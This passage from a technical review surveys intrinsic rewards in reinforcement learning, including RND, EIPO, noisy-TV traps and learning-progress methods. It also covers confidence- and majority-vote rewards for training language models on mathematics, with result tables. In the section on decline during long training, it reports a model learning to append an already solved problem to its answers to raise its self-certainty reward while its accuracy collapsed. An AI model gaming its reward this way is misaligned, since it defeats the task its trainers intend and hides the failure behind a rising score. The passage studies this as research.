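| Gravitar | 1,999 → 1,246 | 3,426 → 3,906 | 1,682 → 1,090 |
| James Bond | 722 → 840 | not tested | 13,416 → 3,972 |

RND made PPO succeed in Venture, where Rainbow succeeded without it. In James Bond, RND lowered PPO's score by 70% but did not lower Rainbow's, perhaps because Rainbow's score was already very low. The experiments differ in more than the learner, so we can't tell from the table which difference mattered. Montezuma's Revenge is the only one of these four games in which RND helped in every experiment. NoisyNets gave the most consistent gains with Rainbow, but Chen and colleagues found that it did not reliably improve PPO.

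### Letting the task reward set the weight

Chen and colleagues built a small maze to show how a bonus can distract an agent. A spot at the top gives one point for every step the agent spends there. Coloured dots appear at random places in a corridor at the bottom, and the agent keeps earning a bonus from them because they keep moving. Agents with RND tended to stay with the dots and did worse than agents that learned from the task reward alone.

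Lowering λ would help in this maze, but no single value works everywhere. Chen and colleagues tried five weights in each of six Atari games. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved RND in James Bond but made it worse in Yars' Revenge. The right weight was also hard to guess from the type of game. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a fairly high weight worked better there than a very low one.

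Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance during training. Let J_task(π) be the expected return of policy π from the task reward alone, and J_mixed(π) its expected return from the mixed reward. The aim is to

maximise J_mixed(π), subject to J_task(π) = max over π′ of J_task(π′)

The agent may pursue novelty only if this costs it no points. If an agent could solve this problem exactly, the bonus would only decide between policies that are equally good at the task. But nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy on the task reward alone. The first policy learns from the reward

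(1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

and the method updates α by

α ← α − c · [J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task-only policy)]

where c is a small step size. If the mixed policy scores fewer points than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, which makes points more valuable compared with novelty. If it scores more, α falls and the bonus gains influence. While neither policy scores anything, the constraint does not hold exploration back.

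An EIPO run beat a plain PPO run with a probability of 0.65. EIPO's average score was 15,352 in James Bond, higher than with the task reward alone, and 2,485 in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly higher than with RND. Some of the recovery in James Bond doesn't require EIPO's constraint, since just rescaling the task reward to a standard size brought RND back to 13,474 there and to 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge. But across all the games, rescaling alone helped much less consistently than EIPO.

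Chen and colleagues also checked whether EIPO loses the gains from exploration in the 30 games where RND beats PPO. They subtracted a random policy's score from each score, then divided by PPO's. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND, but nearly all of this comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO's score of 0.2 makes the ratio very large. The medians are more informative, at 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND. EIPO may therefore do slightly worse than RND in these games, although choosing games where RND had done well favored RND.

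EIPO has its own settings, including the starting value of α and the step size. The same values worked with RND across all 61 games. When Chen and colleagues kept them but replaced RND with ICM, the gains became less consistent, and EIPO could not fully suppress a harmful bonus in Enduro. The settings may suit one bonus better than another, though ICM may also be a worse bonus.

### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

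EIPO does not guarantee that the best policy for the task stays the best once a bonus is added. Potential-based shaping does, but its original theorem covers only bonuses that depend on fixed potentials, and a novelty bonus changes as the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) found a way to convert almost any bonus into one that preserves the best policy.

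Their method pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, and then takes it all back. If F₀, F₁ and so on are the bonuses and the episode has N steps, the agent receives on the last step

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. The final step then subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 1.9, the same as the two bonuses combined. Every policy's discounted bonuses therefore total zero, so only the task reward can make one policy better than another. The bonus can still guide an agent that has not yet learned to expect the subtraction.

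A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer choose when to offset each bonus with a deduction, as long as every bonus is offset exactly once and never in advance. Offsetting every bonus immediately would leave no bonus at all. Both versions require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, which holds for RND and ICM. In two small gridworlds, Forbes and colleagues found that the conversions kept agents from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up learning. The later MiniGrid tests by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues gave less favourable results.

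The conversions did even worse in Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that agents with converted bonuses never outperformed agents with plain RND. One possible reason is that, with γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus earned 500 steps before the end requires a final penalty about 150 times as large, and a learner may struggle with such large negative rewards. Applying the penalty sooner avoids this, but then the bonus has less time to guide the agent.

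The same work proposes a conversion that lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, as long as this never makes a worse action look best. This version outperformed plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. Preserving the optimal policy therefore does not have to make learning harder, although it easily can, as it did with the earlier conversions.

### Exploration in these games since then

Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge without relying on a learned novelty bonus. It keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Returning to archived places also addresses a weakness of RND, whose agent can use up part of the bonus at the edge of the explored area, leave and never return.

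Go-Explore scored high enough to expose an error in the task reward. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the game's score rolls over when it passes 1 million, and the Arcade Learning Environment wrongly recorded this as a reward of −1 million. Even the extrinsic reward was therefore correct only up to 1 million, a score no earlier agent had passed.

Researchers now mostly ask how quickly an agent can explore and how little computation it needs. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) describes a 2025 version of Go-Explore in which a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) decides where to return and what to try next, which takes considerable computation. Carlson's own method adds a bonus to Go-Explore's choice of where to return, favouring places next to unvisited areas that the agent has already surrounded. Carlson tuned it on one set of simulated worlds and tested it on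 189 others. It found the goal in 167 of these, compared with 152 for plain Go-Explore. In Montezuma's Revenge it reached a surrounded room sooner in five of six paired runs, but such rooms are rare there and the score did not change, so the score alone would not have shown this benefit.

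## Curiosity in environments with unpredictable noise

In Chen and colleagues' maze, agents with RND stayed near the coloured dots because the dots never stopped moving. Rewards for failed predictions have the same weakness more directly. Agents trained on them can learn to play video games without receiving the score, but one source of endless noise can distract them from everything else.

### Rewarding prediction errors

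With prediction-error curiosity, the agent trains a model f to predict what will follow each action, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake:

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

φ(s′) describes the new state, using either the raw pixels or features that a neural network computes from them. The model makes large errors in an unfamiliar place. As the agent gathers experience there, the errors shrink and other places become more rewarding.

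*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the environment, which learning cannot remove. Variance comes from having seen too little data and shrinks with experience, so it is part of the reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. Bias is systematic error in the model, for instance because the model is too simple. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it can observe only the total error.

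A small example shows how the total misleads. One cell of a grid always shows a 1, and another shows the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The model predicts a number p for each. Its expected squared error is (1 − p)² in the first cell, and in the second

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

Suppose both predictions start at 0.5 and move a tenth of the way towards the observed value on every visit. Both cells initially give the agent a reward of 0.25. The learnable cell's reward falls to 0.03 after ten visits and 0.004 after twenty. The coin cell's expected reward never falls below 0.25, even for the best predictor, so after twenty visits it is over 60 times as large as the learnable cell's reward.

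In an environment where every cell is predictable once learned, a curious agent learns the cells one after another and explores everything. Tests there cannot reveal how the agent would behave near a source of random outcomes, such as a coin being flipped repeatedly.

### Why it works in games

Atari games respond almost deterministically to the player's actions, so they resemble the grid without a coin. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because in a game like Breakout a reward for staying alive is enough to get a high score.

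Curious agents using the better of two kinds of features still outscored a random agent in about 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, while losing returns the agent to an opening screen it can already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use novelty to guide players through a game, which would mean that seeking novelty also raises the score unusually often.

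Curiosity does not always lead to higher game scores. In Pong, the curious agent learned to keep the ball in play longer without winning more points, and in a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones. But noise caused no visible problems in any of the games, so Burda and colleagues built an environment where noise would cause problems.

### A television in the maze

The environment was a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only the task reward never found it. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

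Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. They reported that this "drastically slows down learning" but gave no figure for the delay. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, though. These agents also received the task reward, so they had another signal to learn from once they had found the goal.

The television slowed agents with both kinds of features: those from a network with random weights, and those from a network trained to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. This training tends to filter out whatever the agent cannot affect, so the resulting features might help against a screen that flickers by itself. But here the agent's own action changed the channel, so the agent could trigger reward at will, as with Metoyer's reset action.

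This failure can also happen in a deterministic environment. The model's errors will stay high there if it is too simple, it learns badly or its inputs omit a cause of what it predicts.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Before the experiment, Schmidhuber (1991) had already pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that agents rewarded for prediction errors would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. According to his later review, his design from the year before had rewarded errors. The 1991 paper proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

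In the 1991 design, a second network estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. The network revises its estimate after every observation, and the agent's reward is the change in that estimate. For a coin flip, the estimated error stays around 0.25, and its increases and decreases cancel out.

Schmidhuber tested this in a 100-state world that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed rules fell up to ten times as fast as with random search. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

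How well rewarding improvement works depends on how the agent measures it. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on a problem where each action produced one sample of a different quantity to predict. Some quantities were noisy, some drifted and some were easy to predict. Simple rewards based on the amount of learning, such as how much a prediction had just changed, worked well if each predictor adjusted its own learning rate, lowering it when it could make no progress.

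If an agent predicts coin flips with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, each flip moves its prediction by 0.05 on average, however many flips it has seen, so a reward for changes in the prediction never runs out. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, so does the reward. The predictor must therefore distinguish noise from real change. A quantity that keeps drifting gives it something to learn forever. This is useful in Linke and colleagues' problem, where the aim is to predict everything, but it could distract an agent with a different task.

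### Comparing the new model with the old one

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, apply the idea to large neural networks under the name learning progress monitoring. The model is updated at intervals, and the reward is

r = g(s, a) − log(error of the current model)

where g is a second network that predicts the log error the previous version of the model would have made. Both terms concern observations that the respective version had not yet trained on. For a coin flip they are equal on average, and the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise of constant size, and they rely on experiments for other kinds.

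One experiment used MountainCar, in which the agent controls a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents covered, averaged over five runs:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
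| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Prediction error was among the best rewards without noise but the worst with it, so a designer who tuned only on the clean version would have had good reason to choose it. Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than several other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs.

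In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents rewarded for learning progress reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action produced random images. These were the best results in both conditions. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

Rewarding learning progress can also fail when a pattern is learnable but takes long to discover. Suppose a cell shows digits from a complicated formula, and the model's error stays at 0.25 until it has seen thousands of them. Until then there is no improvement to reward, and the agent may leave before the model learns the formula. Because of the logarithm, the reward also depends on the proportional reduction in error. Reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore earns as much as reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1, though the second usually matters more.

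### Subtracting the noise

Another approach is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and reward only the rest. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a model to predict both the next observation and the variance around that prediction, then subtract the variance from the squared error. For a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small gridworlds with a television under the agent's control, their agents kept exploring, while agents rewarded for the full prediction error largely stopped.

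However, the predicted variance can include errors that the model could still learn to correct. When the two parts of the training objective have equal weight, the best variance prediction is the model's current average squared error, whatever its cause. If the model learns to predict the size of its errors faster than it learns to correct them, the reward for learnable things disappears too.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a similar subtraction from a broader aim, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has seen. Each update changes the error on every past observation. Without discounting, all the changes for one observation add up to its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. The reward is therefore

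r = current error − final error

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. Setting this estimate to zero gives prediction-error curiosity, which is correct if the environment is deterministic and the model can learn it completely.

Their test is close to a large version of the coin example. Each cell of a 30 × 30 grid shows 200 black or white pixels. In the left half every cell has a fixed pattern, and in the right half each pixel is a new coin flip on every visit. The agent starts at the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and how much time the agent spent there late in training:

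| Intrinsic reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, true noise level given | 1.74 | 95.3% |

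The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up staying entirely in the noisy half of the environment, and its model predicted the learnable half about as poorly as an untrained model. Random network distillation (RND) failed only when its input included the noise.

Rewarding one-step improvement did worse than moving at random. This reward, a simplified form of Schmidhuber's idea, is the drop in the model's error on an observation after one update on that observation. In the coin example, the update reduces the error on the flip just seen from about 0.25 to 0.20, but doesn't help predict the next flip. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the improvement is 19% of the error in every cell, so this reward ranks the cells exactly as prediction error does. The improvement is less regular in a neural network, but Bhaskara and Wang also found that single updates could produce large improvements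 on noisy cells.

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the results. Agents using visit counts spent more time there than random agents, yet their models ended up far worse. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time these agents spent on noisy cells, but that cannot be the whole reason. The model learned from one observation at a time, so the order of visits may have mattered too. Random movement was also unusually effective because the learnable half began next to the starting point and had no walls.

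The critic learns from the error that remains after each update, so it treats anything the model is currently failing to learn as noise. Its noise estimates for the learnable cells rose during the first 500 steps and fell only as the model improved. The patterns on this grid were easy enough for the agent to keep learning them, but the critic could treat the cell with the complicated formula as random for a long time. Bhaskara and Wang see some benefit in this, since a model of limited size should not spend training time on things it cannot learn. They have not yet tested the method beyond the grid.

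### When the best policy avoids the useful observation

None of these experiments separates the effects of the reward from those of the learner. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) leaves out the learner and calculates which policies earn the most intrinsic reward.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must commit to either inspection or play. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off for good. If it plays, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

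Inspection is clearly the better way to explore, because an agent that inspected can generate realistic display readings from the known rule and so has missed nothing. If it had chosen play instead, it could never rule out a later alarm, however long it waited without one.

Yet the policies that maximise prediction error choose play for any discount factor below 1. So do those that maximise empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes. A count-based bonus leads to the same choice if the agent collects it for at least 64 steps. These agents already have an exact model of the display's randomness and still choose it, so better learning would not help.

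Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which world the agent is in, favours inspection over waiting for any finite time and any discount factor below 1. If the agent maximises the undiscounted total over infinite time, inspection and waiting tie at two bits. With the probabilities Viteri and colleagues use, an agent that has checked the alarm ten times and heard nothing gives it only a 1 in 1,025 chance of ever ringing, so waiting leaves almost no uncertainty on average. Viteri and colleagues still count waiting as a failure because they require good evidence in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings very late. Someone who trusts the probabilities might accept waiting, since those worlds are so unlikely.

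In a second example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possible worlds, which start out equally likely. Learning four bits at once changes the probabilities by 15/16 + 15/16, or 1.875. Learning each separate bit changes them by 1, so the three add up to 3. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for the second action, even though it learns less, because it learns in smaller steps. Information gain avoids this problem because it assigns four bits to the first action and three to the second.

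Viteri and colleagues also examine compression progress, Schmidhuber's (2010) version of learning progress, which rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of its experience. In their example, a machine has two buttons, one that reveals a fact about the world and one that shows the result of a single coin flip. The machine forever repeats the result of whichever button the agent presses first, so the coin flip is as easy to learn as the fact. If the designer fixes the method of description before deciding which button does what, there is always an arrangement in which pressing the coin button is one of the best policies. Viteri and colleagues leave open whether this would change if the method could take the possible arrangements into account.

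They also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has higher total information gain. This result requires exact probabilities over all the worlds, which large neural networks can only approximate. Total information gain also includes information of every kind, so an agent that maximised it would inspect the alarm even if the alarm had nothing to do with its task.

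## A model's own confidence as a reward for language models

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for being wrong about its environment. Some researchers do nearly the opposite with language models, rewarding them for confidence in their own answers. This training has improved models at mathematics and sometimes at programming, even when the training included no programming. But the gains depend heavily on the model, and longer training often reverses them.

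A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the model is the policy. For math problems, the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Reference answers are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitute rewards they can compute from the model's outputs alone. Amayuelas and colleagues don't count these rewards as curiosity, because they don't involve predicting how an environment will respond.

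Most of these experiments use GRPO, a relative of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

### Self-certainty, entropy and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty. At each position i in an answer of n tokens, the model gives a probability pᵢ(j) to every token j in its vocabulary of V tokens. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

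self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

Entropy is a more common measure of uncertainty. At one position it equals −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j), and the token-level entropy reward is the negative of its average over the answer. A variant, trajectory-level entropy, uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. With a vocabulary of two tokens, changing their probabilities from 90/10 to 99/1 raises self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61 and lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.06.

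Majority voting scores answers rather than individual tokens. The model answers the same question several times, and every answer that agrees with the most common one gets a reward of 1.

These signals track correctness when the model is already mostly right. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the most common answer among 64 samples is correct about 95% of the time, even if all the wrong answers are the same. Confidence indicates correctness less directly, but models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions.

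### Majority voting on two questions

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), with k = e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. A real update goes only part of the way.

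Take k = 2, which doubles the odds of the majority answer in each round. On the first question the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the second it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the vote always goes to the more likely answer, the results are:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, either question | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
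| Correct answers, first question | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| Correct answers, second question | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The reward rises equally on both questions, but average accuracy stays at 50%. If 80% of questions were like the first, accuracy would rise from 56% towards 80%, the share of questions on which the majority answer was correct from the start.

He et al. saw much the same in a real model, which they trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct.

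### How researchers chose the signal

Zhao and colleagues trained mainly on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Self-certainty worked better there than the several other rewards they tried. With negative entropy as the reward, the model with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) ended up repeating a single character. The total log-probability of an answer favoured ever shorter answers, and the average log-probability per token favoured longer ones.

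That makes self-certainty a tuned reward in the same sense as the rewards in Hungry Thirsty. It did best with certain starting models, one learner and one kind of problem, so another signal could do better if any of these changed.

### From mathematics to code

The best evidence for transfer comes from programming tests that Zhao and colleagues gave to models trained only on mathematics. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict what a given program will output.

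| Model and reward | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| with reference answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| with self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.6% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| with reference answers | 75.0% | 20.0% | 53.8% |
| with self-certainty | 75.0% | 19.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
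| with reference answers | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| with self-certainty | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |

Training on math with self-certainty as the reward improved programming in all three models, and all three scored higher on CRUXEval-O than when trained with reference answers. Using the same reward to train the 3B model on programming problems also raised its MATH500 score from 54.4% to 57.2%.

Some of the improvement came from learning to respond properly. On one programming problem, the untrained 3B model returned only the placeholder comment from the prompt. After 30 training steps it wrote a complete but incorrect program, and after 40 steps it wrote a correct one. Trained models also tended to reason in words before writing code, which may have helped them on both tests.

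The 3B model's gain on LiveCodeBench depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, it scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the starting model, though its CRUXEval-O score still rose to 39.0%. In OLMo2-7B, which is from another model family, mathematics training of either kind did little to improve programming performance.

Even within mathematics, a gain on one test can come with a loss on another. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on the MATH problems with token-level entropy as the reward. After 80 steps, its MATH500 score rose from 59% to 79%, but its score on AIME 2025, a harder competition, fell from 50% to 31%. AIME is short, so the drop amounts to only five or six questions.

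Length limits may explain part of the difference. Answers could be up to 3,072 tokens long on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. In examples from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the untrained model found the right answer but kept rechecking it until it hit the limit. A reward for confidence discourages rechecking, which helps when the limit is low but may hurt on problems that need long reasoning.

### The same signals on other models

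Zhang and colleagues compared the signals on several Qwen models. The table shows MATH500 accuracy, and "collapsed" means that training had broken down by that step:

| Starting model | Untrained | Self-certainty, step 20 | Self-certainty, step 80 | Token entropy, step 20 | Token entropy, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 54.0% | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 53.2% | 72.0% | 70.2% |
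| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 61.9% | collapsed |

At step 20, self-certainty was the better signal for Qwen2.5-3B, but token-level entropy was much better for both Qwen3 models. A researcher who chose between the two signals using Qwen2.5-3B would have picked the worse one for Qwen3-4B.

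Neither signal helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had been further trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's low initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved when trained with self-certainty as the reward, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved.

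Some instruction-trained models do improve when rewarded for their own confidence. Using self-certainty as the reward, Zhao and colleagues raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's mathematics score from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% using reference answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had also been fine-tuned, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost exactly the same as with reference answers. But the base version of Llama3.2-3B stayed near zero, probably because it could not handle the chat format. Even within Qwen2.5, the larger models needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question to train stably.

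### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A gain on one model may also be weak evidence about the reward that produced it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with GRPO, using deliberately poor rewards. The only internal signal they tested was majority voting, with labels that each model had produced before training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH500. After 300 training steps, its accuracy had risen by 29.1 points when it was rewarded for matching reference answers and by 27.1 when it was rewarded for matching majority-vote labels. But it also rose by 24.1 points when only answers matching a known wrong label earned a reward, and by 21.4 when the rewards were random. The gain from majority voting is therefore weak evidence that this model learned anything from the votes.

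The wrong and random rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models. Majority voting also failed to produce similar gains on at least one other model. Random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so they don't help every Qwen model either.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to about 96%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 8.2%.

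Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues show that this limit, called clipping, favours behaviour that was already likely. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised some test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to training that activates memorised answers. Consistent with this, rewards based on reference answers did clearly better than the other rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that some papers also underestimated how well the models performed before this training, which would make any training look better.

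*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns against treating low entropy as the goal, since a model can become confident in a poor solution.

### Decline during long training

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty first raised Qwen2.5-3B's score and then lowered it below the starting level, with no change of model or task. The number of correct MATH500 answers, regardless of format, fell from 291 to 289 after 20 steps and to 261 after 40. (Their text gives 235 for step 40, but their breakdown adds up to 261.) Correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 and then fell to 261. The early gain therefore came entirely from formatting, and the model's mathematics got worse once there was little formatting left to fix.

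Zhao and colleagues report a better outcome for the same model and dataset. Over two passes through the problems, accuracy stayed near its peak with self-certainty as the reward but declined with an entropy reward. The two groups used similar but not identical settings, so whether accuracy holds up with self-certainty may depend on details of the learner.

The outcome also depends on which version of the model measures confidence. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model scored its own answers.

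He et al. ran majority-vote training for longer, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 problems. At first it did as well as training with reference answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the settings mostly delayed the decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The form of the decline depended on the signal. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, while entropy rewards produced repetition. The decline was slowest with self-certainty and majority voting.

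Some of He and colleagues' runs did not collapse, although they call eventual collapse inevitable. The majority reward stayed over 80% accurate in a 1.5B Qwen model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. In the corresponding base model, the reward was almost always wrong by step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from training with reference answers.

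### Why more problems can cause collapse

In the example where 80% of majority answers are right, accuracy rises to 80% and stays there. Strengthening each answer separately therefore can't explain why accuracy rises and then falls, so training on one question must affect the answers to others.

The number of training problems affects whether the model collapses. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems but consistent collapse with 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, the model still improved on two other mathematics tests.

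Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model of N questions that each have two possible answers, + and −. The preference for + on question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is a leaning shared by all questions, and λ is the strength of its influence. The probability of + is p = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). With three votes per question, training pushes zᵢ by an average amount proportional to

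F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which always favours the answer that is already more likely.

Each uᵢ changes only when its own question comes up, so it changes more slowly when there are more questions. The shared leaning v changes with every question, so it doesn't slow down. As long as the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79%, a small shared leaning towards + or − reinforces itself. With enough questions, it outweighs the individual preferences before they settle, and the model gives the same answer to everything. All its votes then agree, so it gets the maximum reward.

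Ding estimates the number of questions at which this happens as

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial leaning, which comes from random sampling. F₀ is the starting value of F, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. If the preferred answers start at 60%, ln(F*/F₀) is 0.70. If they start at 75%, the logarithm is 0.026, so collapse takes about 27 times as many questions as at 60%. Above 79%, no number of questions is enough to cause collapse in this model.

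Zhang and colleagues found that uncertain (high-entropy) models gained the most at first, while He and colleagues found that they collapsed sooner. An uncertain model may have more formatting errors to fix but also be easier for a shared leaning to take over, which could explain both findings.

Ding's simulations matched the formula. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared leaning prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. But forecasts based on the untrained network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. A bonus for varied answers across questions stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but another shared pattern then became dominant and accuracy still fell.

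Where reference answers exist, training can switch to them before the decline. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one epoch with self-certainty and then one with reference answers, and the model scored 67.2% on MATH500. Two epochs with reference answers gave 64.4%. The difference is only 14 problems out of 500, so it may be partly due to chance. Averaging the advantages computed from self-certainty and from reference answers throughout training did not help. After one epoch, the model scored 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for reference answers alone.

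## Evolved drives in surroundings that people have changed

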